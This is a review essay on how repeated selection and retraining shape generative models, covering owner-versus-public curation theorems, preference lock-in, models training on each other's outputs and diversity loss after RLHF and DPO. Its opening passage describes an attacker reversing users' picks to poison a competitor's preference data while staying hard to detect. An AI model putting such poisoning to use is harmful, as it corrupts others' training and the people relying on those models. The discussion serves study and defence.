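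So it matters a great deal which judgements an attacker corrupts. The researchers suggest that reversing a comparison does most harm when users strongly prefer one of the two pictures. The attack might also be hard to notice, because the pictures did not get much worse and the algorithm avoided moving too far from genuine users' preferences. However, the attacker had to model those preferences well, have regular access to the competitor's outputs and know how often it succeeded in corrupting the competitor's data. It is unclear how often a real attacker would meet all three conditions.

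Adding real photographs brought the proportions of the classes closer to those in the real data, where all ten are equally common, but did not restore the users' preference for aeroplanes. Reference data pulls a model towards whatever that data contains, so it limits the damage from hostile picks but does not replace the missing information about what genuine users want. It would counteract the picks just as strongly if they were all honest.

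An owner could also try to detect and discard suspicious picks, but Wei and Zhang warn that this may remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. Like dishonest raters, hostile users who keep picking B produce the same data as a minority that sincerely prefers it.

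## If the owner and the public both select outputs, whose choice survives?

A text often has to get past two selectors before a model learns from it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes this process for public text, where people choose which of a model's drafts to publish, while automated ranking, moderation and data filtering determine what stays visible and what enters the next training set. The selectors may favour different texts. For example, an owner may prefer cautious answers while users share the entertaining ones.

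In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which an owner and the public take turns selecting outputs. They conclude that the owner decides which outputs can survive and the public only chooses among those. They also claim that no such loop can preserve variety, give both sides equal influence and reach a result independent of its starting point all at once. Both conclusions depend heavily on how the loop combines the two sets of selections.

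### The four steps of a round

The owner and the public each place a fixed value on every possible output. A round then goes as follows:

1. The owner looks at pools of K outputs from the current data and picks from each, using the selection formula from the previous section.
2. The owner trains the next model on its picks.
3. The public looks at pools of M outputs from the new model and picks by its own values, for instance by upvoting or sharing.
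4. The public's picks join the dataset for the next round.

The analysis assumes that each new model reproduces the owner's picks exactly, and that the original data shrinks to a negligible share of the dataset. It also assumes that values never change and that the public has a single set of them, which leaves out disagreement among users.

### What the theorems claim

Call the outputs that a side values most its favourites. According to Falahati and colleagues, the long-run result depends on how the two sets of favourites overlap:

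| Favourites of the owner and the public | What survives |
|---|---|
| The same | The shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the outputs that are favourites of both |
| None in common | Whichever of the owner's favourites the public likes best |

Outputs that both the owner and the public favour survive in the same relative proportions as in the original model, and the share of all other outputs shrinks exponentially. Suppose an owner likes short answers, whether dry or funny, and the public likes funny answers, whether short or long. Only short, funny answers would survive. Falahati and colleagues call this a lowest common denominator, because it removes whatever only one side valued. They also see a problem with full agreement, which they call a consensus trap, because variety disappears faster when both sides have the same preferences.

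In all three rows, the surviving outputs are those the public likes best among the owner's favourites. Social choice theorists call this rule a serial dictatorship. It also explains another of the paper's theorems, that neither side can gain by misreporting its values. The owner already gets one of its favourites, and the public does best by choosing honestly among the outputs the owner has left. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport normally requires a dictator, and the owner fills that role here.

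The impossibility theorem says that if the two sides have different favourites, a loop can't meet all of these conditions:

- *Full coverage*: outputs that only the owner ranks top and outputs that only the public ranks top both keep a share of the probability in the long run.
- *Symmetric influence*: swapping the two sides' values leaves the result unchanged.
- *Independence from the start*: any two original models that can produce every output lead to the same result.

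According to a related theorem, when the owner and the public take turns selecting, the process can't always meet three conditions together: it gives the same result whichever side goes first, it leaves no alternative that both sides would prefer, and it reaches one definite result wherever it starts. Falahati and colleagues attribute this to a first-mover advantage, which the loop then amplifies.

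### Do the public's picks reach the next model?

Step 4 adds the public's picks to the data. But the equation that Falahati and colleagues analyse omits those picks, because it sets the next model equal to the current one after the owner's selection alone. The results that follow are new calculations using the published formulas and invented values, not figures from the papers.

Suppose a model writes only two outputs, *a* and *b*, equally often. The owner values *a* 1 point more than *b*, and the public values *b* 1 point more than *a*. Under the published equation, with very large pools, the probability of *a* rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. These figures would be the same if the public preferred *b* by 100 points. The public also couldn't choose among the owner's favourites. If two outputs tied as the owner's favourite, the ratio between their probabilities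 would never change, whatever the public thought of them.

The public gets some influence if its picks supply the owner's next pool, which seems to be what step 4 intends. With very large pools, each selection multiplies an output's probability by its exponentiated value and rescales. After t rounds,

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,(r_O(x) + r_P(x))}$$

where r_O and r_P are the values to the owner and the public. The outputs with the highest total value survive. If the two sides share any favourites, those have the highest total, so the first two rows of the table are correct. The last row isn't. If the owner prefers a by 1 point and the public prefers b by 2, the odds of b against a grow 2.7-fold in each round until a has gone, even though a was the owner's favourite and the owner selected first.

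The survivor may be nobody's favourite. Add a compromise, c:

| Output | Value to the owner | Value to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Here c takes over completely. The theorem predicts a, the owner's only favourite.

If the owner adds the public's picks to the older data instead of replacing it, the loop slows down, but the same outputs win in both examples.

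The owner can still fix the range of possible results if its preferences are so strong that it would lose more from any other output than the public could gain, or if it uses a hard filter. The selection formula never gives an output zero probability, but real owners do block some outputs, as Meta did with low-scoring drafts of its AI characters' replies. An output that never passes such a filter can't come back, however much users would have liked it. The public would have the same veto in a loop fed entirely by its picks, since an output that nobody shares would also disappear. This veto therefore depends on being able to block outputs much more than on selecting first.

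### How much going first is worth

The owner and the public take turns selecting outputs in a repeating loop, so going first amounts to having one extra selection at the start. That can change the long-run winner only if the winner depends on the starting shares.

With very large pools, the order of selection doesn't affect the shares at the end of a full round, because multiplying by the two sides' factors in either order gives the same product. If the owner prefers a by 2 points and the public prefers b by 1, a wins as long as its starting share is above zero. If both gaps are 1 point, the selections cancel out and the shares return to their starting values after every round. With pools this large, the conditions in the theorem on order conflict only when there is an exact tie, and the result then depends on the starting shares.

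That balance is fragile because even a slight difference between the gaps would eventually leave only one side's choice, as Zhao and colleagues found for loops without reference data. While the balance lasts, the owner has the advantage of selecting just before each release. If the data contains equal amounts of a and b, the owner's selection raises a to 73%, and the public uses the resulting model. The public's selection then brings a back to 50% in the data, and the owner raises it again before the next release.

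Small pools do give a small advantage to whoever selects first. In a pool of two, a selector has a real choice only if the pool contains one a and one b. From an even start, half the pools are mixed when the owner chooses. Its picks raise a to 62%, so only 47% of pools are mixed when the public chooses, and the public can't fully reverse the change. With gaps of 1 point on both sides and the owner going first, a wins if it starts above 44.3% and loses if it starts below. If the public goes first, the threshold is 55.7%. Order decides the winner only when a starts between those two figures, and the effect is slow. From an even start with the owner first, a has 60% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty.

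The claim about honesty also fails once the public's picks feed back into training. Suppose again that the owner prefers a by 2 points and the public prefers b by 1, with large pools. If users pick honestly, b disappears, but if they pick as though they preferred b by 3 points, only b survives. The owner can exaggerate in the same way, so whichever side claims the stronger preference wins.

### Two experiments

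Falahati and colleagues ran two simulations and report that both support their theorems. In one, the outputs were points in a plane, and the owner and the public each had their own circle of radius 1. Each valued points inside their circle at 1 and points outside it at minus twice the distance to its edge. The dataset started with 1,000 points scattered evenly over a square with sides of 10. In each of 100 rounds, the owner selected 100 points, a simple statistical model fitted to them generated 200 new ones, and the public selected 50 of those to add to the data.

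When the circles were identical, the points gathered inside the shared circle. When the centres were 1.5 apart, the points gathered where the circles overlapped. Adding up the two sides' values would also produce both results, so neither is evidence for one account over the other. The useful test had the centres 3 apart, and the circles didn't touch. The points reportedly settled in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best, as the theorem predicts.

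This result may not depend on who selected first. In this set-up, total value is highest at the two points where the circles come closest to each other, one on the owner's circle and one on the public's. Both have a value of −1, so any slight advantage for the owner will break the tie. The paper gives the owner's selection a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the effect of every difference in value, and states no temperature for the public's. If the public's was the usual 1, the owner's preferences counted twice as much, which is enough to explain why the points ended up in the owner's circle. Separating the two explanations would require giving both sides the same temperature and then swapping the order, a test the published experiments don't include.

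The other simulation used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and gave each side a preferred sentence length. The dataset began with 10,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. In each round the owner selected 1,000 sentences, GPT-2 trained on them for two passes and wrote 2,000 new ones, and the public selected 1,000 of those. The paper describes the preferred lengths twice, once in its main text and once in the caption to the results, and the two descriptions differ:

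| Favourites | Main text (owner / public) | Caption (owner / public) | Reported average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 / 4 words | 4 / 4 words | 4 |
| Partly the same | 2–4 / 4–6 | 1–3 / 3–5 | about 3–4 |
| None in common | 1–3 / 5–6 | 3–4 / 5–6 | about 4 |

The discrepancy matters most in the last row. If the owner wanted three or four words, an average of four is the owner's acceptable length closest to what the public wanted, as the theorem predicts. If the owner wanted one to three, an average of four is outside both ranges, and the result is a compromise that the theorem rules out. The caption is probably right, because the discussion of the results also gives the owner's range as three to four words. But a reader can't be sure, and this is the paper's only test with a language model.

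The middle row is hard to interpret whether we follow the main text or the caption. The ranges share exactly one length, which is four words in the main text and three in the caption, yet Falahati and colleagues report that the averages stayed within "the overlapping range". An average also hides the mix of sentence lengths, since a model that writes equal numbers of three-word and five-word sentences averages four words without writing any four-word sentences. The experiment does show that repeated selection can move a real language model to a target both sides share within ten rounds, but it is weak evidence about who wins when they disagree.

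### Letting either side judge each pool

The owner and the public could also select in the same round instead of taking turns. Suppose a coin toss decides which of them picks from each pool, and the next model trains on all the picks together. This is the loop with several preferences from the previous section, which the same team analysed in a separate paper, with the owner and the public as two groups equally likely to pick.

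With very large pools and equal gaps, a and b end up at 50% each from any start that contains both. The side whose favourite is rarer gains more from the pools it judges. If a starts at 90% and both gaps are 1 point, pools that the owner judges yield 96% a, a rise of 6 points, while pools that the public judges yield 23% b, a rise of 13. Averaging the two raises b from 10% to 14% after one round, 31% after five and 44% after ten.

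This result meets all three conditions of the impossibility theorem: both favourites survive, swapping the sides changes nothing, and the starting shares don't matter. The abstract of *The Alignment Game* applies the theorem to any "recursive BT-based curation mechanism" (BT stands for Bradley-Terry). The coin-toss loop is recursive and uses the same selection formula, so Falahati and colleagues claim too much. Two outputs are enough for a counterexample because the theorem allows any compact space of outputs, including a set of two.

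The theorem does hold for selectors who take turns with large pools. Both sides' favourites can survive only if they have equal total value, and the original model then determines their shares. The conflict is therefore between coverage and independence from the original model. Symmetric influence doesn't contribute to it, because an output's total value doesn't depend on which side contributed which part.

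| Pool size | Owner's gap for a | Public's gap for b | Taking turns, owner first | A coin toss for each pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1 | Starting shares | 50% a, 50% b |
| Very large | 2 | 1 | All a | 71% a, 29% b |
| Two | 1 | 1 | All a if it starts above 44%, otherwise all b | Starting shares |
| Two | 2 | 1 | All a if it starts above 5.5%, otherwise all b | All a |

The table shows that an even split requires pools of more than two outputs. With two outputs per pool and equal gaps, the owner's and the public's selections exactly cancel out, and the result again depends on the starting point. Three outputs per pool are enough to restore the even split, but b then takes roughly 50 rounds, instead of ten, to rise from 10% to 44%.

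Exaggeration still helps with a coin toss, but much less. If the public honestly prefers b by 1 point, the owner can't push a above 79%, however strong a preference it claims, because the public still judges half the pools. If both sides exaggerate without limit, each side's favourite returns to 50%. In the paper on mixed preferences, Falahati and colleagues prove a general condition under which neither side's favourites vanish. For two outputs and equal odds, each side must prefer its favourite by more than about 0.69 points.

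*Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a master's thesis (Falahati, 2026), concludes that joint selection can keep a stable balance between preferences, whereas when the two sides select in stages, the order "plays a critical role". The calculations support this contrast but not the emphasis on order, which matters far less than whether an output must satisfy both sides or only one.

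Adding reference data is another way to avoid the impossibility result, even when selectors take turns. Suppose that a tenth of the data in each full round comes from a fixed source with equal amounts of a and b. With large pools and gaps of 2 and 1, a settles at 92% and b at 8% from any start. If the gaps are equal, both settle at 50%. All three conditions hold again, and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that data from outside the loop dwindles to nothing. But the owner would normally choose the fixed source, and b survives only because that source contains it.

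Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee a good result for either side. In the example with the compromise, c, taking turns with large pools leads to a model that always writes c, which is worth 2 to each side. A coin toss leads to a model that writes a and b equally often and never writes c. That is worth an average of only 1.5 to each side, so both would have preferred the compromise. The coin toss would keep c only if each side valued it at more than about 2.36. An output survives a coin toss only if at least one selector likes it a great deal, while an output that nobody minds does better when it has to pass both selectors. Full coverage is therefore a good goal when both sides' favourites are worth preserving in themselves, as with political viewpoints or styles of fiction, but a poor one when a decent compromise exists.

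An owner could easily set up the coin toss by filling part of each training set with its own picks and the rest with users' picks from unfiltered outputs. It would have good reason to hesitate, because unfiltered outputs include some that it considers dangerous. If it blocked those beforehand, it would again be deciding what can survive. The owner would also choose what share of the pools it judged. With gaps of 1 point on each side and large pools, judging 70% of them would raise a to 93%, and judging more than 73% would eliminate b.

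## When does the starting point decide the outcome?

When an owner and the public take turns picking from pairs of outputs, and each prefers its own favourite by the same margin, the owner's favourite wins only if it makes up more than about 44% of the initial data. The outcome is path dependent, meaning it depends on the initial model or on early choices as well as on what people prefer. In real systems, path dependence could come from the base model, from users whose tastes change with what they see, or from other models' outputs in the training data. Researchers have measured the base model's influence in working reward models. The evidence for the other two sources comes mostly from theory and simulated users.

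### What the base model passes on

Training reweights the answers the base model already writes, so rare answers need stronger optimisation to become common. In the earlier example where raters prefer A to B by 70 to 30, A needs an optimisation strength (β) of 5.4 to reach 50% if the base model writes it once in a hundred tries, and 16 if it writes it once in a million. Raters may also never see such a rare answer, because an owner that draws 30 drafts per prompt would find a one-in-a-million answer on about one prompt in 33,000.

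The base model also affects the scores themselves. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, while those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and freedom. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing ever and half for the worst, and took both sets of words from lists that psychologists had validated. The Gemma and Llama groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. Among their ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models had on average five about relationships and none about achievement or freedom. The Llama models had on average 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom.

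The difference was already there before any reward training. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to these words, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers also used the link between rewards and probabilities that underlies DPO to calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. For "the greatest thing ever", this reward was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

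The number of comparisons needed to remove the difference depends on the models and the training method. Roughly 100,000 comparisons closed the gap between Gemma and Llama, but not the gap between either of them and Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings. The researchers trained only small models and measured only two kinds of value.

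An inherited bias in the scores can be harder to overcome than a low starting probability. Suppose a base model writes "love" three times as often as "freedom", and raters are evenly split between them. If the scores are accurate, the trained model keeps the 3-to-1 ratio whatever β is. If the reward model has inherited a bias that scores "love" half a point higher, a β of 5 raises the ratio to 37 to 1. Stronger optimisation helps a rare answer that raters prefer, but it also magnifies any mistake in the scores.

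### When users come to like what they see

The retraining loops in earlier sections assumed that people's preferences never change. Wei and colleagues let them drift. They describe each output by a list of features, such as topic and tone, and users' shared taste by a list of weights on those features, so that an output's value is a weighted sum. After each round of selection and retraining, users' taste w moves a fraction δ of the way towards the average features of what the new model writes:

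$$w_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,w_t + \delta\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$$

Here φ̄ is the list of average features. (Wei and colleagues write β for δ.)

This process can end at any single output. If the model writes only one output, every pool consists of identical copies, so users' picks can't change the model, and their taste drifts until it matches that output. Users then like the current output best, so small amounts of anything with different features die out. If their tastes were fixed, such an end point would usually be unstable, because a few copies of something they liked better would spread. Users can't tell apart two outputs with the same features, so neither displaces the other, and the process locks in a kind of output rather than one specific output.

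Even a tiny initial lead can decide which output dominates. These figures are new calculations from the published formulas, for two outputs, a and b, with no features in common. Pools are very large, choice sharpness (τ) is 5, δ is 0.1, and users start out neutral. If a starts at 51%, it reaches 83% after ten rounds and 99% after thirteen. If a starts at 49%, b gains share just as quickly. If users' tastes stayed neutral, the shares would not change.

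If users start with a preference, the result also depends on how fast their tastes change (δ). If a starts at 80% but users value b 0.2 points more, b wins when δ is 0.1, because users' picks change the model before the model changes their taste, but a wins when δ is 0.5.

Wei and colleagues prove lock-in only under a much stricter condition. In this example, their proof guarantees lock-in on a only for cases where a starts above 87.5% and users' taste already nearly matches it. Lock-in can happen well outside those limits, as the 51% case shows.

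They also prove that with enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point from any start. In the two-output example, with reference data split evenly between a and b, "enough" means more than 71% of the training data. At 50%, reference data only weakens the lock-in. If users start neutral, a settles at 73% when it starts ahead and at 27% when it starts behind. With fixed preferences and very large pools, any share of reference data would give a single end point, so drifting tastes make the starting point's effect much harder to remove. The theorem guarantees a single end point only with far more than 71% reference data. At a choice sharpness of 5, it applies only if users' picks make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. The authors acknowledge that they derived this limit from worst-case constants.

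The experiments used simulated users. In the main experiment, an image model was retrained on pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while users who initially preferred cats pushed the same model towards cats. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. In a test on news texts, GPT-2 wrote about sport more than 90% of the time after ten rounds with users who liked sport, while users who liked science and technology pushed it towards that topic.

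These results are weak evidence about drifting tastes. The drift rate was 0.01, so after 20 rounds the users' original taste still made up 82% of their current taste. Fixed tastes would have produced almost the same pictures. The runs with 90% real photographs don't test the theorem well either, because the photographs alone should keep every class between 9% and 19% whatever users pick. A run with a drift rate of 0.3 is more informative. Users' taste for aeroplanes weakened at first, because the model was still producing a mixture, then recovered as aeroplanes became more common. The model still moved towards aeroplanes, but more slowly. A direct test of path dependence would give users the same taste and start them with different models.

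### Do real people's views follow the model?

Experiments suggest that AI models can change people's opinions. Wei and colleagues cite work in which writing with a biased AI assistant shifted people's later opinions on the subject. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, cite similar effects from co-writing, AI-powered search and conversations with chatbots. They point out that such studies mainly test AI's influence on people, often in a laboratory. A feedback loop also requires the changed opinions to affect the model through training.

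They hypothesize that this loop will eventually make a population settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people each take noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and try to estimate it. The people report their beliefs to the AI, which combines them and announces the result. People then treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own reports, so they count the same evidence twice. The next announcement includes the double-counted beliefs, and so on.

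Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group locks in when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, both weights only need to be above 0.1 for confidence to grow exponentially. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so the earliest ones fix the group's belief.

This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI averages people's reports, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the group locks in only if λ₂ is above 1, meaning that people trust the AI's announcement more than their own evidence. The theorem also rules out settling on exactly the right value, but it doesn't determine how wrong the locked-in belief will be. A large group whose members make independent errors would get stuck close to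 the right value.

A simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted produced the same kind of convergence. The simulated people held opinions on contested subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In one run, opinions that started in two camps were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. Since one language model played everybody and followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, this is poor evidence about how people would behave.

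The more important evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages and found sudden, lasting drops after OpenAI released new GPT versions. They call this the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs. They also found that variety increased in some cases, possibly because people were learning to use the models for more things.

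A drop at a release date suggests that the new model had an effect, but it shows this only if nothing else changed at the same time. A release can attract different users or encourage existing ones to try different tasks. People can also ask about fewer things without changing what they believe. Even if the new model did narrow users' beliefs, that would show only that it influenced them. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to trace a belief from users' messages into the training data and back to users through the next model.

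### When models train on each other's outputs

Models also learn from other companies' models. For example, training on WildChat passes on the caution of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* studies two models that retrain on mixtures of real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs, with users selecting some of the outputs. If both models use enough real data, the pair settles at the same stable point wherever it starts. But giving one model more human-selected data can make it worse by its own users' standards.

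Training a model on more of its users' picks can move it away from what they want, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first model's users want detailed answers and don't mind if they are less warm. Training on more of their picks makes its answers 1 unit more detailed and 1 unit less warm. A second model trains on those answers, and for each unit of warmth those answers lose, its own become 1.5 units less detailed. The first model then trains on the second model's answers. It gains 1 unit of detail from its users' picks but loses 1.5 through the second model, so it ends up half a unit less detailed than before.

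The paper's own example, a text model and an image model that feed each other, also has a loss of half a unit at its balance point. But retraining would move the models away from that point, because part of any deviation from it grows by a factor of 1.64 each time it passes through both models. The paper's theorem covers only pairs of models that converge, so it doesn't apply to this example. The reversal is still possible in a stable system, as the example with detail and warmth shows.

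In the main experiment, two image models trained on CIFAR-10 had simulated users, who preferred warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. Each round used 8,000 pictures per model, half real photographs and half selected outputs. The researchers then added 2,000 selected pictures to the warm model's training data and compared the long-run results in six settings, which differed in how much each model learned from the other.

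In four of the six settings, the warm model got at most 30% of its synthetic data from the cool model, and the extra selection made its pictures warmer. In the fifth, it got a larger share from the cool model, and the extra selection made its pictures less warm. In the sixth, the two models depended heavily on each other, both scored poorly with their own users, and the extra selection made little difference.

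The reversal happened because the extra human-selected pictures included some from the cool model, in the same proportion as the rest of the synthetic data. Adding more of them therefore also added more cool pictures. An owner could avoid this by adding only pictures that its own users had picked from its own model. The researchers describe these experiments as stress tests that prove the effect is possible. The experiments used extreme colour preferences, and some of the resulting pictures were almost a single colour.

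In one test, one copy of a small Qwen model learned to summarise long articles and another learned to paraphrase short texts. Each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but both improved on the other's kind of text. An owner that tested only the intended task could therefore miss the influence of another model.

### Who chooses the reference data?

Reference data can make the starting point irrelevant, but the owner normally chooses that data. Meta, for instance, mixed older Llama training data into each version of its AI characters.

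Wei and colleagues treat this choice as a way to steer the system. In one experiment, users liked aeroplanes, but the platform chose to protect four other classes, requiring frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the pictures. When half of the training data was reference data split evenly between the ten classes, the four protected classes each ended up at between 5.9% and 7.7%. An algorithm then searched for the smallest amount of reference data that would guarantee the platform's target. In its solution, reference data made up only a third of the training data, and about 97% of that reference data came from the protected classes. Five other classes, including birds and dogs, got no reference pictures. All four protected classes ended above 8%.

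If tastes drift, whoever chooses the reference data also influences what users want. In the example with two outputs, suppose reference data makes up 90% of each round and contains 80% a and 20% b. The model settles at 82% a, even if users strongly preferred b at the start. Those users end up preferring a, because their taste drifts to match the model's average output. If the owner swaps the proportions of a and b in the reference data, the same users end up preferring b. Users surveyed at the end would say they were content with the model in both cases, so the owner couldn't use their answers to judge whether it had chosen the right reference data.

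## How much variety do models lose to feedback training?

In theory and in simulations, selecting outputs again and again narrows what a model writes. The loss in real language models is harder to measure, partly because "variety" can mean several things:

- *Wording*: outputs use different words and phrases.
- *Ideas*: outputs say different things. Researchers usually estimate this from embeddings, counting two texts as similar if their points lie close together.
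- *Opinions*: outputs take different positions, each in some proportion.

Fifty versions of "time is a river" differ in wording but express one idea. Variety in wording or in ideas can exist within one model or across several. If 25 models each repeat a different metaphor, the variety exists only across the group.

Training can make a model's phrasing more varied while making its meaning less varied, so a study that measures only phrasing can miss the loss. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), further training raised one model's score for varied phrasing in short stories from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered its score for varied meaning from 0.54 to 0.20.

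### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Preference collapse concerns opinions, and occurs when a trained policy gives outputs that a minority prefers far less probability than their share of support. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. Under the formula for the ideal policy, training multiplies the odds of A against B by (60/40)^β, or 1.5^β. The table shows how often the trained model writes A.

| Base model writes A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
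|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 90% of the time | 93% | 99% | 99.8% |

In the top row, the policy matches the raters at β = 1, but stronger optimisation makes it give the answer preferred by a modest majority almost every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the base model's influence. Even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the policy in the bottom row gives answer B only 7% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer it. If the base model almost never writes B, the trained policy almost never writes it either. Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure of distance doesn't remove this bias.

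Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided starting points in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For many pairs of outputs, the base model gave one output nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's predicted split was more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so if each extra token halves it, an answer ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about opinions, because a model can give one long text a tiny probability and still often produce the same view in other words.

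They propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for outputs that the policy seldom writes. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\right]$$

The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when probability is more spread out. If π̂ is the policy that gives each output a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, the whole expression equals a constant minus KL(π‖π̂), so it is highest when π = π̂. In the example, A gets 60% whatever the base model wrote. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty achieves this match in general, except variants that add terms which don't change the optimum.

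Removing the base model from the formula also removes its information about which texts make sense. OPT-1.3B produced gibberish when trained this way. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The formula also gives each wording of an opinion its own share, so if B comes in three wordings that all score the same, A's share drops from 60% to 33%.

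Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to outputs that are reasonably likely under the base model and keep the usual penalty for the rest. With the best threshold for each setting, this brought the model's preferences 13% to 41% closer to the reward model's predictions. But in the Llama test that produced one of their headline figures, a 29% improvement, outputs became less varied overall, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79. The average output also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Because the test compared the trained model with the reward model's predictions, it doesn't show how well the trained model matched people's preferences.

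### Which stage of training narrows the outputs?

In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues (not the PRISM team) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a later study by Liu that also traced the loss to the preference stage. Fine-tuning preserved variety, but after DPO, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA drew answers that all had the same meaning. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so answers that all agree may simply be correct.

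Karouzos and colleagues could look more closely because the developer of Olmo 3 had released copies of the model from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of the model, on 15 kinds of task. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning among the answers, in percentage points, with the base model's level set at 100.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
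|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from imitating example answers, before any preference training. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by only two other models. To make Instruct, its developer trained the Think model on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. The order and content of the training data therefore seem to matter as much as the method, although the study couldn't fully separate their effects.

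GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for Instruct, and programs checked the answers in the reinforcement learning stage, so these results don't test the taste of human raters. An owner that relied on human comparisons might see a different pattern.

Imitation doesn't always narrow a model either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can end up either less or more varied than the texts they should match, depending on the model and dataset. ("Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model returning to its few most common outputs.)

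### When narrowing is an improvement

Errors also count as variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo base model was right in 56% of attempts and Think in 93%. Nobody needs the wrong answers that were lost. A base model may also occasionally produce dangerous instructions, which an owner has good reason to remove.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, to see how much of the loss came from the model giving fewer wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the model had fewer ways of doing the task well. On short programming problems, only 38% remained.

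Fiction has no correct answers, and training can give each reader a better story while leaving readers as a group with less variety. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, while sixteen from Think or Instruct contained about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Someone who wants one story is better off with a trained model, but if a teacher's thirty pupils each asked for one, the class would receive variations on a few plots.

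The results for opinions are less clear. On prompts from PRISM, Think's answers varied 78% less in meaning than the base model's, but they still contradicted one another, and did so more often than Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected several coherent viewpoints or mere inconsistency. An owner that wants a model to represent a divided public would have reason to keep them only if they reflected coherent viewpoints.

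### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar answers were, both within one model and between models. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from the WildChat conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. For each of the 25 models they discuss in detail, they compared 50 answers per request on an embedding scale where 1 means the same. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. The average between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies sometimes shared whole phrases, as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did when advertising the same range of phone cases.

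Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which explains part of the gap between these scores and the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used some of the original answers to make a fairer comparison. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess sameness remains, though less than in the original comparison. In a revised text, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

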